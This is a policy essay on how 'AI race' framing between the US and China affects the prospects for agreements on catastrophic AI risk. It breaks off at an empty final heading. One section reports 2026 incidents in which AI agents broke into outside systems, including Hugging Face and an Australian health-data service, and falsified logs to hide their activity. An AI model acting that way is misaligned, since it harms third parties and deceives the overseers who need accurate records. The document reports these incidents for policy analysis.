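# Frontier AI race framing and the prospects for US–China agreements on catastrophic AI risk

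## The question, the agreements at stake and the terms

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, and both risk an AI system setting off a cyberattack or a crisis that neither wanted. In late September 2026, after a summit, they agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's name for it. Since September 2026, "super intelligence" (SI) has been the administration's official term for all AI, not only systems beyond human ability.

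Politicians, company heads and commentators often describe US–China competition in AI as a race that one country will win. The question is whether that description makes it harder for the two governments to agree on measures against an AI catastrophe, and if so, which measures it affects. Leaders can change how they talk about AI far more easily than they can change its military or economic value, so there is a fairly simple remedy if the description is an obstacle, but effort spent on the wording is wasted if it isn't.

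### Capability, catastrophe and decisive advantage

Frontier capability is what the most advanced AI systems can do at a given time. Much of the argument about racing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents that match or exceed the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work. Most researchers still place this level of capability in the future.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, whether through misuse, loss of human control or a conflict that AI triggers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets the threshold at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, and lists several routes to it. An AGI with goals at odds with human ones might take power. A small group in control of an obedient AGI might use it to dominate everyone else. More slowly, a run of AI-driven disruptions might wear down institutions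 until they fail together. A state that expects its rival to get AGI first might also attack while it still can. This last route is especially relevant here because a state's beliefs about what winning would bring could lead it to attack even if no AI malfunctioned.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The holder must be able to dominate all rivals, so a lead that only makes a country richer, or gives it better weapons for some years, does not qualify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that a race needs a finish line, and that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product because no level of it ends the contest. If AI offers no decisive advantage, the country that comes second can catch up later, and losing matters much less.

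### Three claims inside one phrase

Race framing is the view that the first to reach some AI capability wins, that the rival is trying to get there first, and that restraint therefore means losing. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" states only the first claim and leaves the other two implied. The three claims usually appear together, but any of them can be false while the others are true.

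The value of being first is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. It also cites analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If these sceptics are right, two countries may be in a real race for an advantage much smaller than they suppose.

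Whether the rival is in fact racing is a separate question. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence might upend the balance of power, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to it. If they are right, the United States could slow down without another country getting there first. The claim that a rival is racing can also become self-fulfilling because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

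Restraint may not lead to defeat, even against a determined rival. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, assumes that Chinese companies are close behind and pushing hard. It concludes that a slower United States would probably keep its lead, because much of China's progress comes from following American work. Conversely, a company that holds back may lose customers even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage.

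Negotiators need different remedies for the three claims. Exchanging information can correct a mistaken belief about what the other side is doing. A limit that binds both sides, and that both can check, lowers the penalty for restraint. Neither remedy does much to change the conviction that the winner takes everything, which makes cheating on an agreement seem more rewarding.

### Four kinds of agreement

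The agreements under discussion are, from least to most demanding, an incident channel, a red line, a testing agreement and a verifiable limit. They differ in what each side would have to give up and what it would have to reveal.

An incident channel is a direct line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI incident. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A channel does not slow either country's AI development, but it does oblige a government to admit that something went wrong. Triolo noted that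 each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, that the two would then have to agree on a threshold, and that technical staff would have to run the line.

A red line is an AI behaviour or use that both sides agree must never occur. The standard example is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Each side gives up an option, often one it did not much want, and reveals nothing about itself if the promise rests on its word alone. Some states give up more than others, though. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suspect that a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive.

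Under a testing agreement, the two sides commit to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, or to share the methods or results of such tests. For example, both might test whether each new frontier model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and exchange the scores before release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs such tests on Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI gave the model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's software engine and scored how powerful an attack it could build from each. CAISI also used a smaller set of these tasks to test whether the model would refuse such work, and it never did.

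CAISI didn't need permission from anyone in Beijing to test the model, because Z.ai publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. CAISI downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. A Chinese institute could not do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private. CAISI could also test those American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot arrange. A testing agreement would therefore require the American side to disclose more than the Chinese side, at least while China's best models remain open.

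A verifiable limit is a cap or pause on AI development, with a way for each side to check that the other is complying. One form is a ceiling on the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity) that any company may use to train a single model. Under such a limit, both sides give up speed, which anyone who sees AI development as a race will want to protect. They must also let a rival learn where their chips are and roughly what the chips are doing, because each will fear a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the limit.

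The order is a rule of thumb, since a ceiling set far above anyone's plans requires no one to give up anything, while a red line against a weapon that one side relies on may require that side to give up a great deal. Some measures fall between the steps. ChinaTalk discusses a rule that companies hold back finished models for extra months of safety testing, and notes that the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities at all.

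### Three rival explanations

If the two governments agree on little, or only on measures near the bottom of this ladder, there are three competing explanations, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | If the race talk fades but the stakes stay the same | Incident channels | Verifiable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race framing blocks agreement | Agreement of every kind becomes easier | Hard to reach while the framing dominates | Hard to reach while the framing dominates |
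| Race framing mirrors real stakes | Nothing changes | Possible where interests overlap | Possible only if the stakes or the means of checking change |
| Race framing sorts agreements | Costly agreements become easier, cheap ones hardly change | Possible, perhaps likelier because of the framing | Hard to reach while the framing dominates |

Race framing might block agreements through domestic politics and through the rival government's reaction. A leader who has told voters that the country must win will struggle to defend a treaty that slows its AI development by months. The other government, hearing the same message, takes it as proof that the race is on. If this is right, people who hear AI described as a race should be less willing to support agreements of any kind than people who hear it described otherwise.

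On the mirror view, race language is a symptom of the competition between the two countries, and changing the language would not change the competition or the limits it places on cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, came close to this view in panel remarks reported by VOA. He said that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship can bear.

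The sorting explanation starts from what each agreement would require a country to give up. A government that fears losing the race won't accept a cap on development, but it can accept a hotline, which doesn't slow its development. It may even want the hotline more if it believes the race is dangerous. If this explanation is right, loud race talk, working incident channels and an absence of limits on development should all occur at the same time.

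That is roughly the situation in late 2026, but both sorting and the mirror view predict it, because in almost any rivalry agreements that demand little of each side are easier to reach than those that demand a lot. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which the language changed but the stakes did not, or experiments that deliberately vary the language. Both explanations can also be partly true. If racing by one side provokes racing by the other, talk that began as exaggeration can create the stakes it describes.

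### How far ahead the United States is

How much a country risks by restraint depends partly on the size of its lead. Analysts usually measure that lead in time, by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Those data run to about the end of 2025, but later estimates are similar. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published on 1 December, gives six and a half months.

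Other measures show almost no US lead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) says that Stanford University's AI Index found a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who calculated a 3% gap in early October on LiveBench, a public set of questions and tasks, down from 15% earlier in the year. It also reports that only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Seven weeks later, the gap looked wide again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 points for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and suggests that the lag may be growing to nine months. Part of that increase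 came from a change in the index's method.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a leading American model on one benchmark and fell far behind it on another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 91.4% against 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a difference well inside the margin of error. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Nearly all strong models now score around 90% on the science questions, so small percentage gaps on such tests are a poor measure of the distance between the countries. The gap in months also varies by skill. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall to an American model about six months older, but in cyber skills to one only about four months older.

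The ranking can reverse when models are compared on price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, although OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35.

The evidence best supports an American lead of six to nine months in publicly released models. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this.

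People draw opposite conclusions from America's short lead over China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited a lead of six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk's reply relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American companies have roughly 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals, a gap that US chip export controls help to maintain, and on past trends this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. If so, an American slowdown would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from American releases. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the 6.5 months is thin, and its argument covers moderate slowdowns, not a long halt. Even so, it shows that a short lead does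 not by itself prove that the US would lose the race by slowing down.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Loss of control over AI systems had been only a forecast until 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July, but the activities that led up to it went back to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs and that its agents had also reached other companies' systems. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging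 Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment, the work of making an AI system act as its developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

Anthropic's models have also entered outside systems without authorization, and by September the company had disclosed a fourth such case, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster 2026). That same month, an OpenAI agent was reported to have got into an Australian government health-data service. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson 2026) identifies it as the reporting service for Medicare statistics and mentions another case in which an agent altered a third party's database. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* claims that the two companies "could be" investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but the claim is too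 loosely worded to rely on.

None of these incidents came near a catastrophe as defined above. They matter for diplomacy because they are what Triolo expects an incident channel to carry, and because the Australian case shows that an agent on a test or research task can end up inside a foreign government's systems. All of them involved American companies, which may reflect differences in disclosure as much as in how agents behave. Even so, a duty to notify would have fallen mostly on Washington this year.

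The incidents also influenced some of the companies in the AI race. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since backed some form of slowdown, El Financiero reports, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to do the same.

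## What the two governments say frontier AI is for

American officials describe AI as a contest the United States must lead. China's published plans present it mostly as a way to strengthen the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. If both accounts are sincere, the United States is racing a country that has other goals for AI, and the claim that China is trying to win the same race is false or at least premature. If China's plans leave out what its leaders want, an American slowdown would be riskier.

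### The American case for leading

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, gave the policy its early wording. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), he listed surveillance networks, automated disinformation and rivals' control of key supply chains among "the stakes of systemic rivalry". In a better-known speech in September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he told the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, that computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy would be the three most important families of technology in the coming decade. The United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, but Sullivan said it now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

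If a country aims for a two-generation lead, there is some room for agreement, because once it has that lead it can accept a cap that keeps the gap the same. A country that wants the largest possible lead always has a reason to speed up and to slow its rival down. Sullivan spoke more than two months before ChatGPT came out, and his argument for the largest possible lead did not depend on any belief about AGI.

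That belief spread soon afterwards. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by the online AI policy publication Transformer, reports that senior Biden officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Policy circles in Washington took up the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got there first would dominate permanently. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). No official American body has called for a race to AGI more plainly, but the commission only advises Congress and cannot commit the government.

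The Biden administration's own strategy was more mixed. In October 2024, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan presented a National Security Memorandum on AI at the National Defense University (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*). The memorandum was meant both to keep the United States ahead and to build international agreement on how to govern the technology.

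The Trump administration kept the race language but changed what counts as winning. As quoted by Transformer, its July 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan's main tools are fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, pressure on states not to pass their own AI laws, and more government purchasing of AI, above all by the military. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Transformer reports that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had all but disproved it.

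Neither side can permanently win a race for customers, because a company that loses a market this year can win it back later. Sacks and Krishnan therefore describe the race as a decisive contest even though losing it would be much less final than the loss Biden's advisers feared. A government that shares their view has less reason to fear a rival's breakout, but it still has a commercial reason to dislike limits, because a pause would also hold back sales.

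President Trump's own words are harder to classify. According to Timothy Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times, Trump told a White House press conference on 20 November 2026 that the United States was first in AI and China second, then gave a version of his slogan: "But whoever wins SI wins. Remember that." The New Republic's *Cognitive Decline?* quotes the slogan in a passage about data centres, in which Trump urged communities to host them for a fee and threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build abroad. Voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data-centre construction, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump was using the slogan that day at least partly to persuade Americans to accept data centres.

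At the same press conference, Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. He had also spoken both for and against regulation during the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Frudd reports that he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided that they did not destroy trillions of dollars in value. The White House website gives a clearer order of priorities. The menu above *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a press release from the same week, lists "Lead the World in SI" first, before the economy and national security.

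CNBC asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while also trying to win the race. Bessent replied, in Frudd's account, that these were "two very different" matters. In the race, he said, "we must stay ahead", but an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". This is the sorting explanation, in which the United States can accept a red line that does not slow it down and still commit to winning. Bessent was defending a presidential summit on television, though, and may have come up with the distinction after the fact.

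### Two reasons for controlling chips

In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It cited military and human-rights concerns, saying China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance. Transformer reports another motive, the fear that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Several of the officials who shaped the controls had come from institutes that studied catastrophic or strategic risks from technology. Either motive is enough to justify the policy, so one can't tell from the controls alone how many officials shared the fear about AGI.

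People who defend the controls in public still rely mainly on the military argument. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times in October 2025 that easy access to advanced chips "would only help" the Chinese army compete with American forces. According to the newspaper's *Trade deal or trade truce?* (2025), he and others were alarmed by Trump's August 2025 decision to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell more of them to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's top China adviser in his first term, protested that the United States was risking a strategic advantage "for $20 billion and Nvidia's bottom line".

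Trump went further with the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. In May 2026, The Next Web described sales to China at controlled volumes, with a 25% share passed on. By November he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would accept a complete halt to sales, but he added, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ. KJZZ also reports a split in the cabinet, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring sales and Bessent taking a harder line on China. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

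If AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, each advanced chip sold to China shortens the American lead where it matters most, and a 15% or 25% commission is poor compensation. Sales make sense if winning means that the world runs on American technology, because they keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Transformer reports that Sacks made this case, and Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls and has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. All of them invoke the race, so the phrase alone doesn't predict which policy a speaker will support, and the speaker's idea of what winning means is a much better predictor.

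US chip export controls limit China's AI development without China's agreement. They give the United States some of the benefit of a verifiable limit, by slowing its rival, but don't require it to slow down too. This makes a negotiated cap less attractive to Washington. The controls also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American proposals for limits are disguised attempts at containment.

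### China's plans

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, American defence and technology circles noticed at once. A sponsored article by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race.

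The later plans put more weight on use. AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is China's most comprehensive AI strategy. Its main targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer found no reference in the plan to AGI or superintelligence. It compares AI Plus to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet services through industry, and says the plan's most urgent concerns are the economy and demographic change. In a newspaper article, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

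In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI), in Transformer's translation. The wording is cautious and does not commit the government to a particular method. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that outperforms people. American readers may therefore read more ambition into the plan than its drafters intended.

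The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Because the new term refers to all of AI, their agreement to use it does not show whether either government is trying to build AGI.

In its diplomacy, Beijing presents itself as the side that wants rules. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. He also objected to countries using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt AI supply chains, a clear reference to the American chip controls. In July 2025, three days after Washington published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at a conference in Shanghai. Xi returned to the theme at the White House in 2026, urging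 safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In November, according to Rediff, China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

China would give up little under these proposals. They would not cap the size of Chinese models or the compute used for them, and an end to supply disruptions would bring China more chips. Beijing has been no more willing than Washington to back the slowdown that several American companies now support. On the ladder of agreements, China's offers are close to the incident channel and the red line, as is what the Trump administration says it can accept.

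### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

The claim that China is racing to build AGI is almost as old as China's 2017 AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been using the claim as a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned the White House of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The 2017 plan also had a 2030 target, but it was for leadership in AI generally.

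In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up to AGI" and wanted a trillion-dollar American build-out of computing and power before it did. This is a forecast, so it isn't refuted by China's failure to race in 2026 or by a plan to spread AI through factories.

Most of the China specialists Transformer quotes doubt that China is racing to AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees Chinese developers "racing along other axes": efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little sign in China of the American story that one lab will reach AGI and open a new era. Rendall and colleagues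 are also doubtful, but say only that China does not "yet" appear determined to race.

The specialists rely on China's plans, its spending and its use of compute, and each kind of evidence has a gap.

| Evidence that Beijing is not racing to AGI | Why it is incomplete |
|---|---|
| AI Plus contains no mention of AGI | A public plan for industry would not reveal a secret programme, and the five-year plan does mention AGI |
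| The state has not pooled the country's compute | The United States has not done so either, and its companies are racing |
| Chinese companies spend far less than American ones | They may spend less because they lack chips and capital |
| Leading Chinese scientists favour other routes to AGI | They disagree about the route and still want to arrive |

American companies outspend Chinese ones on AI, but Transformer exaggerates the gap. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, raised in funding rounds and its share sale with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Still, five American technology companies have committed more than $650 billion for 2026 alone, according to The Next Web.

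Chinese companies' intentions are clearer than the government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models trail the best American ones by months. But some prominent scientists, including Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they persuade the government, Chinese money will go to robots that a cap on training compute might hardly affect.

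Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to bet everything on reaching AGI through larger and larger models. China's strengths lie in industry, data from particular sectors and mid-level talent. Her argument fits the public record well. It is also the explanation that should most worry anyone who relies on Chinese restraint, because it implies that the strategy could change if chips became plentiful or if the bet clearly paid off for American laboratories.

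Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state wants China to lead in AI, but no public evidence shows a state crash programme aimed at a decisive strategic advantage. The two camps disagree more about what would make Beijing change course than about what it is doing now. One camp expects Beijing to start taking AGI more seriously and wants the US to build a lead before then, whereas Rendall and colleagues fear that an American sprint would cause that change.

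### Research on race talk

Scholars began to study the framing before Washington adopted it as policy. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race, and of someone winning one. They argued that even without an actual race, the rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could close off dialogue between countries. The paper is conceptual and does not measure whether the rhetoric has these effects.

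Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) compares what Americans say about a Chinese drive for AGI with what China appears to be doing. He accepts that the two countries compete but rejects the claim that they are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer discusses his warning that this claim could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The comparison can show that the claim lacks public evidence, but the prophecy would fulfil itself only if Chinese leaders responded to it, and documents from Washington cannot establish that they do.

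Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the argument that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He leaves aside whether the race exists. The argument makes sense only if a lead gained through deregulation lasts, regulation slows companies, and speed without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri tests each assumption against published evidence and rejects all three. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

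That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the American lead measured in months has not shrunk comparably. Abiri supports the second assumption partly with research on environmental rules, which can prompt companies to innovate. The comparison may suit testing or disclosure requirements, but it does not suit a cap on compute, which is meant to slow development.

Abiri is more persuasive about the argument's political effects. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that year that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and in the same speech accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armed forces. Abiri concludes that this way of thinking reduces international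 coordination to "toothless declarations of principle". But much of the coordination being proposed was already fairly weak, and he gives no example of an agreement that would have been stronger without the race argument.

Transformer's investigation, which draws on a paper by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces who spread the race framing through advertisements, congressional testimony, policy submissions, appointments and political donations. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg faced the Senate over Facebook's handling of user data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting Beijing. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the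 lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every policy proposal, including one on copyright.

Transformer describes two networks of influence. One connected Anthropic, the research institutes RAND and CSET, and the foundation Open Philanthropy with Biden's advisers, and it favoured tight chip controls. The other, around Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and Sacks, has close ties to the Trump White House and favours deregulation. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, but the article criticises that network too. Transformer's editor co-wrote the underlying paper, so the article is not an independent check on the research.

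The investigation shows convincingly that companies found the race story useful. It cannot show how much the companies changed policy, because officials who already feared China would have welcomed the same message from anyone. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and the race story could be true even if companies profit from it.

The article describes two episodes that bear on agreements. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington to call for cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Both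 episodes fit the view that race framing blocks agreement, the first through debate inside the rival country and the second through politics at home. But they are only two episodes, and the account of the first is third-hand.

Xiao makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The essay argues that the race framing hides how far the two countries' AI industries depend on shared supply chains, talent and open research. Xiao also argues that the framing rewards speed over safety and leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile moves, so officials find it hard to propose cooperation without appearing to concede an advantage. AI makes this distrust more dangerous, Xiao adds, because a malfunction can look like a deliberate attack and leave little time to determine which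 it is.

Xiao presents no data, and criticism of race framing also serves Beijing, since the framing helps to justify chip controls. Xiao says sweeping agreements "may be unrealistic" and proposes that the two countries start with exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on AI failures, talks about terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. Xiao blames race talk for much of the distrust between the countries but still expects these less demanding agreements to be possible while the distrust lasts.

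### The reply that the race is real

People who think the race is real can accept nearly everything the specialists say about AGI. SCSP, which hosted Sullivan's 2022 speech, describes a defeat in which the United States has a smaller industrial base, a worse geopolitical position and a diminished military advantage. It calls a losing scenario "plausible" and says China already uses its technology platforms to extract data and punish those who defy it. China could bring about such a defeat by patiently spreading AI across its industries, as AI Plus is meant to do, and this would not require a superintelligent machine or a single winner.

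The military version of the reply is supported by more specific evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A country can want that advantage without being interested in AGI. People who believe in the rivalry need not oppose every agreement. Liao, for example, supports clear limits on which military decisions machines may make, because commanders under pressure could come to depend on their recommendations.

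In a *Foreign Affairs* essay written after he left office, Sullivan describes an old American assumption behind the policy, which was that Beijing was running the same race a few steps behind, as an imitator that depended on Western technology. He still writes of prevailing over China, but says Washington needs "a clear definition of success" to do so. If a main architect of the policy thinks success still needs defining, an American negotiator would struggle to say how large a lead an agreement has to protect.

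Bessent's version is the least careful. According to Frudd, he told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that frontier American laboratories were the best defence. But the best-documented attack by AI agents in 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face, came from OpenAI's systems. Chinese models may well help criminals, especially since anyone can download them, but the incidents that have caused the most concern so far do not support his claim.

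These replies show that the United States and China are serious rivals in AI and that falling behind could be damaging. They give much weaker support to the third claim in race framing, that restraint means losing. A speech about rivalry can't settle whether a limit would make the United States lose its lead, because that depends on whom the limit binds, how long it lasts and whether each side can verify compliance.

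### What public statements can prove

Officials choose their words for an audience. Trump used his slogan while urging reluctant towns to accept data centres, and OpenAI made its warnings in a request for favourable policy. Chinese officials use a plan about productivity to tell ministries and provinces what to fund. Their talk of human control and shared benefits appeals to countries that resent American export controls, and their silence about AGI gives Washington less reason to tighten those controls. Xi may mean what he says, but he would have reasons to say it even if he didn't.

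Private remarks are somewhat better evidence than public statements. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote, as quoted by Transformer, that every background conversation they had with Biden's top officials "came back to China". But those officials were still talking to journalists, and they had a record to defend in their last days in office.

A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements when those actions require sacrifice. Biden's chip controls cost American companies sales in a large market, which suggests that his officials meant what they said about keeping a lead. Trump has allowed some of those sales while repeating that the winner of AI wins everything. Either he doesn't think chips will determine who wins, or he values trade and revenue enough to take the risk. China has no visible state programme for AGI, but the chip shortage limits what it could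 build, so this is weak evidence about what its leaders would choose with enough chips.

The language has also changed too little to show what effect it has. Bessent wrote in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent in charge. By November he was announcing an understanding with Beijing on military AI while still saying that America must stay ahead. His race rhetoric evidently did not prevent talks or a verbal red line, which counts against the claim that such rhetoric blocks every kind of agreement. Whether it would block a verifiable limit is untested, because neither government has offered one.

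## Formal models of racing and mutual restraint

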